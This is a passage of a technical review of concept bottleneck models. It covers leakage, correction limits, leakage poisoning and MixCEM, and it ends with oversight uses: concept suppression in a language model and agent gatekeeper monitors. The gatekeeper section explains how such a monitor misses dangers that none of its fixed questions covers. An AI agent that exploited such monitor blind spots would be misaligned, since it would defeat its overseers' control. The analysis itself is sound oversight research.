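| Black box | 64.8% | 68.6% | 92.5% | 92.9% |

The residual added about 19 points for birds and 23 for animals with the reduced sets, but at most about one point with the full sets. This is expected if the residual mainly carries what the concepts leave out.

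The correction limit gives a more direct test, because a model that exceeds it must be using something besides the named concepts. On the reduced AwA2, Marcou and colleagues put the limit at 76.2% with their linear predictor. All three models with a second channel were about 15 percentage points above it before any corrections.

For birds, the published limit of 84.9% is too low. It is the accuracy of a linear predictor on the reduced CUB, but in the 2025 experiments a small non-linear network that also saw only true concept values reached 87.6%, and a fully corrected ProbCBM reached 87.8%. The real limit is therefore at least about 88%. The hybrid with 50 extra units reached 87.5% after full correction, which is above the published limit but doesn't show that the hybrid exceeded what the concepts alone allow. The Residual Stochastic CBM, at more than 90%, and the CEM, at 92.1%, do exceed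 the real limit.

Passing the line doesn't show that corrections work. The animal models passed it with their concepts uncorrected, and a model that ignored its concepts could pass it too. A rising curve is evidence that the model uses its concepts, and ending above the line is evidence that it also uses unnamed information. On the reduced CUB, Marcou and colleagues obtained a curve that rose and ended above the line.

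They didn't compare their model with a version that has the loss but leaves the residual unchanged after a correction, so it is unclear how much updating the residual contributes. Their model did better than a CEM after a few corrections and slightly worse once every concept was corrected. On the full AwA2, where the true concept values identify every animal, its accuracy stayed below 100% even with every concept corrected. A second channel can apparently lower accuracy somewhat when the concepts alone would have been enough.

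### When the new value is the model's own answer

Skirzyński and colleagues also corrected the leaky robot models with the models' own rounded answers, which shows how accuracy changes when a concept's representation is replaced but its value stays the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots they corrected, using the concepts from the labelling rule. The energy-based CBM (ECBM) learns how well an image, a set of concept values and a label fit together.

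| Model | Own answers | True values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |

The last column shows how much it mattered whether the value was true. By that measure, the CEM responded at least as strongly as the standard CBM. The comparison is rough, because the procedure picked different robots for each model. But the CEM first had to make up for the 16 points it lost through the replacement. Even true values left the ECBM slightly worse on average, because it predicts from the image until someone corrects a concept and then switches to predicting from the concepts.

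Part of the loss from replacement may come from false certainty rather than lost information. The detectors did no better than chance on knees, so a CEM would pass on a mixture of its "present" and "absent" lists. Rounding turns that mixture into a firm yes or no, which is wrong half the time.

A ProbCBM can also fail to respond to corrections because of how it learns. When a person corrects a concept, the model replaces the representation computed from the image with a fixed one for "present" or "absent", and training shapes these two to match the detector. If the detector can't recognise the concept, the two end up almost identical, so choosing between them changes little. Skirzyński and colleagues saw this most clearly in a version of the task where 87.5% of the robots were Glorps and the label depended on three concepts, two of which the detectors couldn't recognise. The ProbCBM labelled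 every robot a Glorp, and corrections rarely changed that until they covered every concept. The CEM also trains its two lists on the label, and its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.9% after full correction.

The evidence suggests that corrections can work when there is a second channel if training prepares the label predictor for them. But the corrections in the bird and animal curves use values typical of the species, which partly reveal the correct label, and nobody has tried the full-correction loss on the robots, where the rule is known.

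Researchers could test whether corrections still work by training hybrids with 20 and 500 extra units, with and without the loss. They would use only familiar kinds of feet and leave one clearly visible part, such as the mouth, out of the concept set. They would then correct one concept at a time by entering the true value, the model's own rounded answer, or a deliberately false value. If corrections work, true values should raise accuracy, the model's own answers should leave it unchanged, and false values should lower it by about as much as the rule predicts. Choosing concepts that the detectors recognise well would keep false certainty from affecting the comparison.

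### Robots with unlisted feet

The other dispute is about inputs that differ from the training data. The robot concepts taken from the training sample cover only six kinds of feet, so they can't show whether an unfamiliar foot is pointy. A model with a second channel could in principle detect the shape from the picture and use it.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with true concept values:

| Model | Before correction | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts |
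|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

The black-box network reached about 88%, and none of the models beat it. The CEM came closest, matching it after one correction. This was better than the standard CBM before correction, but well below the 92.0% that the standard CBM reached with "pointy feet" in its concept set. Skirzyński and colleagues knew which concept was missing, so they could look for the cause of each failure.

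For the CEM, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell pointy from flat feet using the lists of numbers the CEM computed for its six foot concepts. They fitted the probe once on robots with unfamiliar feet and once on the training robots, and tested it on unfamiliar feet both times. They also measured how much a pointy foot raised the CEM's score for "Glorp".

| Training run | Probe fitted on unfamiliar feet | Probe fitted on training robots | Effect on score, familiar feet | Effect on score, unfamiliar feet | Accuracy, familiar feet | Accuracy, unfamiliar feet |
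|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 89.9% | 11.3 | 7.7 | 90.4% | 83.1% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 57.6% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 8.4 | 0.1 | 89.9% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 47.5% | 13.3 | 0.9 | 91.1% | 71.2% |

A probe trained on examples of unfamiliar feet can recover their shape from the CEM's numbers with at least 99% accuracy. But the CEM encodes the shape of an unfamiliar foot differently from that of a familiar one. A probe fitted on the training robots did worse than guessing in two of the four runs. The CEM's label predictor learned from those same robots, and in runs 2 to 4 its output barely changed with the shape of an unfamiliar foot.

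Run 1 is an exception. The two forms happened to be similar in that run, and accuracy on unfamiliar feet was 83.1%, above the 77.4% that the listed concepts allow. So a second channel can supply a cause missing from the listed concepts, though whether it did so in this experiment seems to have depended on chance differences between training runs.

The ProbCBM's problem is again its fixed representations, which contain almost no information about a concept like knees. Its accuracy fell after the first few corrections and had only returned to its starting level by the time every concept was corrected.

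The ECBM was already inaccurate before correction. It uses one internal encoding of the picture both to detect concepts and to predict the label, and Skirzyński and colleagues suspected that learning the six narrow foot concepts had damaged this encoding. They retrained the model four times without the concept terms in its loss, and average accuracy before correction rose from about 75% to 82%, improving for both familiar and unfamiliar feet. The ordinary ECBM reached 87.3% with the concepts from the rule, so the damage depends on which concepts the model has to learn.

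All of these results use perfect corrections. When the corrections came from a simulated expert who was right about 80% of the time, they lowered accuracy on average for all three leaky models, by 0.7 points for the CEM, 2.5 for the ECBM and 3.1 for the ProbCBM. The standard CBM still gained 3.8 points, although it started from a lower accuracy than the CEM and the ProbCBM.

### Leakage poisoning

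An input can also be unfamiliar because the image has changed, for example through noise or blur. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2025 that, for such inputs, the second channel can make a prediction wrong even when every named concept is right. They call this effect leakage poisoning.

In the invented example of a CEM, the list for "striped wing" was (1, 1) on a red-throated bird and (1, −1) on a white-throated one. If noise disturbs the network, the list might come out as (0.2, −3). A person who corrects the wing selects that list, so the label predictor receives numbers unlike any in its training. In a strict CBM, the same correction writes a 1 even if the image is noisy. The more concepts a person corrects in a strict CBM, the closer the label predictor's input gets to what it was trained on, but in a CEM the effect of the noise remains even after every concept is corrected.

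To measure the damage, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set up to 10% of the colour values in each test image to their minimum or maximum. Before correction, no model named more than 12% of the noisy birds on the reduced CUB or 20% of the noisy animals on the reduced AwA2. The table shows what happened after a full correction:

| Model | Birds, clean | Birds, noisy | Animals, clean | Animals, noisy |
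|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, probabilities | 79.6% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| ProbCBM | 87.8% | 87.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Hybrid CBM | 87.5% | 24.3% | 92.4% | 28.6% |
| CEM | 92.1% | 44.6% | 96.7% | 35.5% |
| Intervention-aware CEM | 96.1% | 78.0% | 96.8% | 42.1% |
| MixCEM | 96.6% | 90.4% | 98.5% | 83.7% |
| True concept values only | 87.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The hybrid lost 63 points on each dataset, even though every named concept was set to its true value. It clearly fails the minimum standard that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, which is that a model should be at least as accurate after a correction as a predictor given only the corrected concepts.

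A complete concept set doesn't prevent the problem. In the full AwA2, the true values of the 85 concepts are enough to identify every animal. But after a person had corrected all 85, a CEM classified only 44.8% of noisy images correctly, compared with 98.9% of clean ones.

The two models at the top of the table have identical results with and without noise, because a full correction leaves nothing from the image in their bottlenecks. This contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper, which lists the ProbCBM among the models that keep their leaked information after a correction. The ProbCBM's rising curve on the reduced CUB comes from a model that becomes strict as a person corrects it.

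### How MixCEM limits the damage

MixCEM (Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model) is designed to keep the second channel for normal images and close it for abnormal ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues based it on the observation that concept detectors become less certain when an image is noisy.

Like a CEM, it has a "present" list and an "absent" list for every concept. Each list is the sum of a global part, which is the same for all images, and a residual computed from the image:

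list = global part + (1 − H(p̂)) × residual.

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p̂) is its entropy in bits, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when p̂ is 0.5. The residual keeps 86% of its strength if p̂ is 0.98, but only 3% if p̂ is 0.6. When a person corrects the concept, the model selects one of the two lists but doesn't recompute the entropy, so a residual that was at 3% strength stays at 3%.

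Three parts of the training support this design:

- An extra loss term measures the label error when the model has the true concept values and the global parts but no residuals. The label predictor therefore learns to work without the second channel.
- Training switches residuals off at random. The finished model does the same 50 times for each image and averages the predictions.
- After training, a further step adjusts the concept probabilities on validation images so that they reflect the model's real uncertainty.

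The extra loss term seems to matter most. Giving it a small weight worsened the response to correction on both clean and noisy birds. Leaving out the random switching made little difference on either, though it did matter for celebrity faces. Unlike this term, the full-correction loss keeps the residual in place, so it doesn't prepare the label predictor for bad information. The intervention-aware CEM, which also trains on corrected concepts, did much better than an ordinary CEM on noisy birds but only slightly better on noisy animals. A hybrid trained with the full-correction loss might therefore respond well on clean images and still fail on noisy ones.

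MixCEM's advantage held for other changes to the images, including blur, rotation and lower resolution. In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models to judge whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits was above a threshold, with only five of the digits as concepts. They then tested the models on photographs of house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's area under the ROC curve was about 31 points higher than the CEM's, but only 3 points higher than the ProbCBM's.

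MixCEM was also tested on a version of the bird photographs in which each species has a typical background during training, such as an aircraft carrier, and a different one in the test. This shows what happens when a second channel learns the background as a shortcut. With the reduced concept set and full correction, MixCEM's accuracy on the changed backgrounds was more than 10 points higher than that of the intervention-aware CEM. With the full concept set and no corrections, ProbCBMs did better than MixCEM, probably because their fixed representations carry less information about the background.

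MixCEM does not fully solve the problem. Even after full correction, it scored lower on noisy images than on clean ones, by 6 points for birds and 15 for animals. On clean images, it beat the predictor with only true concept values by 9 points for birds and 22 for animals. On noisy images, those leads fell to 3 and 7 points, so the second channel contributed only about a third as much. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that if an image is so distorted that an expert can't recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and the leaked information may still do harm.

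### Familiar photographs and unfamiliar causes

The favourable and unfavourable results for second channels are compatible because they come from different tests. Espinosa Zarlenga and Marcou and colleagues used new photographs of species the models had already seen. Wing colour, for example, is missing from the 22 bird concepts, but it varies across the training photographs and helps to separate species that share concept values. Encoding it reduces the label error, so the model learns to encode it in the second channel. Wing colour also helps to separate the same species in the test photographs.

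In the robot task, training provides no such push, because the six foot concepts already cover every foot in the training sample. The full-correction loss wouldn't help either, since it rewards a residual only for supplying what the concepts miss in the training data.

In a third case, the channel did learn the missing concept, but noise in the image garbles it. MixCEM was built for this case and falls back on the named concepts. Falling back doesn't help with a robot whose feet are unfamiliar, because all six foot concepts are false whichever unfamiliar shape they have. If the detectors rule out all six with high confidence, the gate doesn't even close. MixCEM can limit the harm from a second channel, but it has no mechanism for detecting a new cause.

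An experiment on the robots could separate these explanations. Researchers would train a MixCEM and a hybrid with the full-correction loss on three concept sets: one with "pointy feet", one with the six familiar kinds, and one with no foot concept. They would then test each model on familiar feet, on unfamiliar feet, and on familiar feet in noisy images, correcting every concept each time. For unfamiliar feet, the threshold is 77.4%, the most that any model can reach from true concept values without knowing the shape of the feet. With no foot concept, the second channel would have to learn the difference between pointy and flat feet during training. If the models exceed 77.4% with that set but not with the six familiar kinds, a second channel can supply an unnamed cause, but only when the training data requires it to learn one. If they don't exceed 77.4% with either set, the only dependable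 remedy for an unfamiliar cause is to name it.

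## What incomplete concepts mean for oversight by concept editing

Someone overseeing a model in use usually doesn't know whether a cause is missing from its concept set. She sees an input, a list of concept values and an answer. After checking the values and correcting any that are wrong, she has to decide how much to trust the answer.

### When every displayed concept is right

Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct answer. On the reduced AwA2, which has nine concepts, a linear predictor given only true concept values still gets about one animal in four wrong. Confirming the concepts rules out detector mistakes but not other sources of error.

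The remaining doubt varies from case to case. In the infection example, the best answer is right for 95% of patients with neither symptom but for only 70% of those with a fever and no cough. A doctor who has confirmed "fever, no cough" should therefore trust the answer less than one with the average accuracy of 81.5%. A developer with enough past cases could show the 70% beside the answer.

Correct concept values don't show what caused the answer either. In a model with a second channel, information outside the named concepts may have determined it. In a hard CBM, the concepts do determine the answer, but a detector can reach the right value from the wrong evidence. Suppose one hospital treats mostly severe cases and stamps its X-rays with a mark, and the detector has learned to report swelling whenever the mark is present. The value will be right for most of that hospital's X-rays, so a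 radiologist who checks it will usually find nothing to correct.

### Tracing the errors that survive correction

A sample of past cases with known labels can show more than any single case. A developer can use it to find out why errors remain after full correction:

1. Record the true value of every concept by examining each input, rather than copying what is typical of its class. Enter these values and count the wrong answers.
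2. Train a flexible label predictor on true concept values from other cases, and count its errors on the same sample. If it makes fewer, the original label predictor was partly at fault.
3. Train another predictor that receives the input as well as the true concept values. If it makes fewer errors still, the input contains information that the concepts miss.
4. Show experts the cases that only this last predictor gets right, and ask what they have in common.

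In the infection example, suppose the label predictor wrongly answers "infected" for everyone who has only a cough. The counts might then be:

| Predictor | Errors among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Original label predictor, true concepts | 265 |
| Best label predictor, true concepts | 185 |
| Predictor that also reads the notes | 120 |

The label predictor accounts for 80 errors, and missing concepts still account for at least 65. These are net figures. Changing the answer for patients with only a cough corrects 140 predictions but makes 60 correct ones wrong, so a developer can't always assign an individual error to one cause.

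Leaky models need a check before the first step, because entering a true value also erases leaked information and can create new errors. The check is to enter the model's own rounded answers, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with the robots, and measure how much accuracy is lost through the erasure.

For the robots with concepts from the training sample, the second step would have ruled out the label predictor as the problem, since the fully corrected CBM was within about a point of the limit. Skirzyński and colleagues also built a task with the opposite diagnosis, in which no concept is missing. Its inputs are images of completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. Each of the 27 concepts records whether one row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and a board is valid if all 27 are true.

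The models could decline to label a board, and the researchers set the threshold for declining so that the models would be right on 99% of the boards they labeled. Even with every concept verified on the declined boards, three of the four architectures still declined 38% to 49% of them. Their label predictors remained uncertain about invalid boards that broke only a few constraints. Replacing the label predictor with the known rule would determine the labels of all these boards.

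A known rule also protects against wrong training labels. When Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, a CBM that used the true rule lost no accuracy, a CBM that learned its label predictor lost about five points, and a black-box model lost about 20.

Full correction suits an occasional audit better than daily use. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the work a model saves as the share of boards it labels minus the average share of concepts people must check. On the clearer images, a standard CBM saved 79.8% with no checks and 81.9% when people checked up to three concepts on each declined board. When they checked all 27, the saving fell to 74.5%.

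### Deleting a concept from every prediction

If the diagnosis points to the label predictor, a developer can try a model-wide edit. The simplest edit sets a concept's weight to zero, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did for "dog" in a model whose training pictures of tables all included dogs.

Suppose the score for "table" has weights of 4 for a dog, 3 for legs and 1 for wood. A wooden table with legs and no dog scores 4. Deleting the dog's weight leaves that score at 4, because the missing dog added nothing. This probably explains why deletion alone helped so little in the experiments. Yuksekgonul and colleagues then scaled up the remaining weights to restore the original total. In this example, the weights become 6 for legs and 2 for wood, and the table scores 8.

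The table below shows the gains in percentage points. The first three rows come from ten tests in which the researchers knew the misleading concept. The other rows come from the user study, in which 30 volunteers each edited models for nine tasks.

| Edit | Without residual | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept deleted | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Known concept deleted, other weights scaled up | 9.3 | 5.8 |
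| Model retrained on images like the test images | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| Random concepts deleted | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Volunteers' choices deleted | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Best choices, made using test accuracy | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Model retrained on images like the test images | 20.4 | 22.4 |

The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and removed the ones that made no sense. They didn't know which association was false or how accurate the model was. On average they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. All 30 volunteers improved their models on average, but only eight improved all nine of them. The volunteers were machine learning researchers and practitioners, so experts in other fields might do better or worse.

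The study measured accuracy only for the class that the volunteers edited. Scaling up the weights for "table" can also make the model classify a wooden chair as a table, so a developer should check the other classes before accepting such an edit.

When a model has a residual, an edit may leave part of the deleted cue in place. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted the residual to pictures in which every table appeared with a dog, so the residual could also learn to use the dog. In the controlled tests, deleting and scaling recovered 46% of the gain from retraining when the model had no residual, but only 31% when it had one. The volunteers' edits recovered 49% without the residual and 42% with it. The accuracies behind these figures have standard errors of about two to five points, so the difference in the volunteers' results could be due to chance.

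A direct test would compare the edited model's answers on pairs of pictures that differ only in whether a dog is present. If the score for "table" still falls when the dog is absent, the model is still using the dog as a cue through something other than the deleted concept.

### How a deleted cue comes back

A model can also recover a deleted cue from other named concepts. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied this on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so models tend to learn the background instead of the bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

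Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" and "forest", and the researchers removed them. They then compared ordinary retraining with their own method, CBDebug, which has three steps:

1. Use the model's scores for the marked concepts to estimate how strongly each training image shows them.
2. Give each image a weight that breaks the link between those concepts and the label. Suppose 45% of the images show waterbirds on water and 5% show waterbirds on land, and the numbers for landbirds mirror these. If background and bird were unrelated, each combination would make up 25%. The common kind of image therefore gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and the rare kind gets 25/5, or 5.
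3. Blend unwanted concepts into some of the low-weight images without changing their labels, for example by mixing a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

They tested post-hoc CBMs and PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are typical patches of training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the birds and on MetaShift, a set of everyday images:

| | Post-hoc CBM, birds | PIP-Net, birds | Post-hoc CBM, everyday | PIP-Net, everyday |
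|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% | 84.5% | 52.4% |
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 74.4% | 73.9% | 55.0% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% | 89.3% | 57.3% |

Removal alone harmed the post-hoc CBMs, which used only about 10 to 30 concepts. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that these models had relied on the background and had neglected concepts that describe the birds, leaving little useful evidence after the removal. PIP-Net, which had 100 to 200 concepts, improved slightly.

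After ordinary retraining, other background concepts appeared among the top five for each class, including "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. After CBDebug, the top concepts described features such as beaks, wings and tails.

The improvement from 25.8% to 51.9% is large, but with two classes, guessing would score 50% in every group. The background no longer systematically misled the model on its worst group, though the model was hardly better than guessing there. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and the second step alone did slightly better on average (55.6%).

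CBDebug can remove only cues that appear in the concept list. Enouen and Galhotra argue that concepts discovered from data help here, because they expose shortcuts that would otherwise be hidden among other concepts. If so, a concept set meant for oversight should include cues that the developer hopes the model will not use, such as backgrounds and hospital marks. A list of bird parts could be complete for identifying species, yet an overseer using it could not see that a leaky model relies on the background.

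### An edit that removed the benefit of corrections

A model-wide edit can also look harmless but make later corrections useless. This happened when Skirzyński and colleagues constrained the robot model's weight on knees and the weight became zero. A developer might impose this constraint because knees occur in both types of robot and the detector couldn't recognise them.

The edit would have passed ordinary checks. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy on new robots before correction rose. But knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting, so after the edit, full correction raised accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight.

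The fault was in the detector, and the edit removed a real cause from the label predictor. A better repair might keep the negative weight but feed in a fixed, neutral value for knees until someone supplies the true one. Predictions would then no longer depend on the bad detector but would still respond to a correction. A developer needs to test any model-wide edit with both the detector's values and the true ones.

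### Suppressing concepts in a language model

In March 2026, Guide Labs applied concept editing to harmful text using Steerling-8B, its language model with about 33,000 named concepts. Guide Labs sampled prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the WildGuard dataset and measured how often the model produced a harmful response.

The intervention combined two methods. Suppression reduces the concepts that are active during a harmful response. Response steering records the concept values that go with a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and applies them to the harmful prompt. Together they reduced harmful responses from 80% to 29% without retraining. Guide Labs reports a larger effect than it got by training a different model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrective examples.

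Guide Labs calls this an initial evaluation of its own model. The comparison with retraining is indirect because the two methods were applied to different models. The published result also doesn't separate the effects of suppression and steering.

Steering also differs from correcting a concept. The imposed values describe a refusal rather than the prompt, so a person who uses them is choosing the answer, as the doctor did when she entered "no fever" to get the diagnosis she wanted. This can be a sensible way to stop a harmful response, but a person or system must first recognise that the prompt calls for a refusal. A full test would also need harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would produce no harmful responses.

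In the remaining 29%, the suppression may have been too weak or aimed at the wrong concepts. The harmful content may also have come from the 100,000 learned concepts or the unexplained remainder, neither of which had names when training ended. Guide Labs doesn't break the failures down by cause, but it could do so by rerunning those prompts with stronger suppression, and then with the learned concepts and the remainder switched off in turn, while checking that the model still writes coherent text.

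### Systems that ask an AI agent fixed questions

A newer kind of system, which supervises AI agents, also makes decisions from a list of named properties. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, sending emails or making payments. A second model answers fixed questions about the agent's next step, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that such a system is a concept bottleneck model, with the questions as its concepts and the rule as its label predictor.

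Companies now sell models for this purpose. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service for questions with a limited set of answers, such as which action an agent should take next. Datadog, a software monitoring company, uses it to help score the risk of commands that agents write, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

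Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper*, from November 2026, sets out a complete design. Before an agent acts, a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 receives the user's task, the material that the agent has read and the proposed action. For example, the task might be to refund $45 for a damaged item, while the agent proposes a refund of $450. The model answers five questions:

- Is the action within the scope of the task?
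- Is it destructive?
- Does it follow instructions hidden in something the agent read?
- Is the risk low, medium, high or critical?
- Should the system allow the action, ask a human or block it?

Thresholds in ordinary code then allow the action, block it or send it to a person. If the rule is wrong, an overseer can read it and change it. For example, a rule that blocked only actions that were both destructive and out of scope would let an agent delete files whenever the deletion was part of the task. Changing "both" to "either" would fix this for every later action.

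A danger that no question covers is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent is sending a customer her invoice and attaches a file that also contains other customers' addresses. The action is in scope, destroys nothing and follows no hidden instructions. If the rule used only the first three questions, every answer would be correct and the rule would still allow the email, so an overseer would have no answer to correct.

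Overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 40 of 1,000 proposed actions should be stopped. Of these, 30 are out of scope, destructive or the result of hidden instructions, and the other ten are dangerous for reasons that none of these three questions covers. With perfect answers to all three, the system makes the right decision 99% of the time but lets a quarter of the dangerous actions through.

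The last two questions in Microsoft's design could catch some of these cases, because a model can rate the email as high-risk for any reason it detects. They act much like a second channel. The overseer can't tell from an answer of "high" that the addresses were the problem, and she can correct the answer to the final question only if she already knows the right decision.

Adding a concept takes far less work here than in an image model, because nobody has to label thousands of examples. The developer writes another question, such as "Does the message reveal one customer's data to another?", and adds it to the rule. OpenAI's service accepts up to 400 questions at once. But the developer still has to think of the question, and the model has to be able to answer it. No question helps if the text the model receives leaves out the relevant fact, such as a freeze placed on a customer's account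 an hour ago.

Microsoft reports that the model's answers never changed when the options were reworded, reversed or shuffled, and changed in 1.3% of cases on average across a wider set of alterations. This shows that the answers are consistent, but not whether the five questions cover the dangers an agent can create.

### Editing concepts in ordinary networks

Developers can also edit concepts in a network that has no bottleneck. In 2024, Laguna and colleagues described a method that uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept's value from the network's activations. When a person supplies a new value, the method changes the activations as little as possible until the probe predicts that value. The rest of the network then computes a new answer.

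The correction limit doesn't apply to such a network, because its activations still hold everything else it has extracted from the input. However, a person can correct only the concepts that have a trained probe. Even then, if two groups of activations both encode "striped wing" and the probe reads only one, later layers may continue to use the other after the edit. The same overlap makes hybrid CBMs fail to respond to corrections. Training can reduce this overlap, as Espinosa Zarlenga found when he applied the full-correction loss to a black-box network.

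Sparse autoencoders, which Stammer and colleagues used as a source of concepts, offer another route. The patterns they find don't quite add up to the network's activations:

activations = sum of active patterns + error.

A developer who edits one pattern has to decide whether to keep the error. Keeping it preserves the network's performance but leaves a channel that nobody can inspect or correct. Discarding it closes that channel but loses any useful information it carried. Steerling-8B has the same structure by design, with a remainder instead of an error.

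How much the discarded remainder matters depends on the task. Stammer and colleagues' image classifiers used only a limited number of patterns, yet stayed within two points of the original models' accuracy. Guide Labs' smaller language models lost nearly half their advantage over chance on HellaSwag when trained without the remainder. Choosing among a fixed set of classes probably requires much less of the information in a network than continuing any piece of text.

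### What the tool is worth and what developers should report

Some evidence supports concept editing. Volunteers improved models in about half a minute per task without new data, and the corrected robot CBM outperformed a black-box model when its concepts were well chosen. On the clearer Sudoku images, a standard CBM labelled 79.8% of boards at the required accuracy without help, compared with 2.6% for a black-box network.

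Critics reply that these successes depend on someone having named the right cause. Enouen and Galhotra add that correcting individual cases repairs only surface errors, and that the same faulty reasoning will reappear in new cases. Both assessments fit the evidence. Concept editing is a good way to repair errors whose causes are on the list, but finding no problems with the listed concepts is weak evidence that no other causes exist. When an unanticipated error could do serious harm, an overseer also needs a check that doesn't depend on the same concepts.

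Developers could make these limits visible by reporting a few measurements:

- **Accuracy after full correction.** This belongs beside the accuracy before correction, the best accuracy reached from true concept values alone, and that of a black box. The developer should state who supplied the values and whether they examined each input.
- **Completeness by subgroup.** The subgroups should include kinds of input that were rare or absent in training.
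- **Residual share.** This is how often the answer changes when the developer replaces or switches off all unnamed information. For a model like Steerling-8B, that means the learned concepts as well as the remainder.
- **Errors that survive correction.** The report should give their number, how much harm they could do and what the diagnostic found about their causes.
- **Effects of model-wide edits.** Each edit needs results before and after correction, for every class or group it could affect.

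In the robot task, results by subgroup would have pointed to the missing foot concept if the test included unfamiliar feet. With the concepts from the training sample, about two thirds of the errors that remained after every concept was corrected were on the 40% of robots whose feet were not described by any concept.
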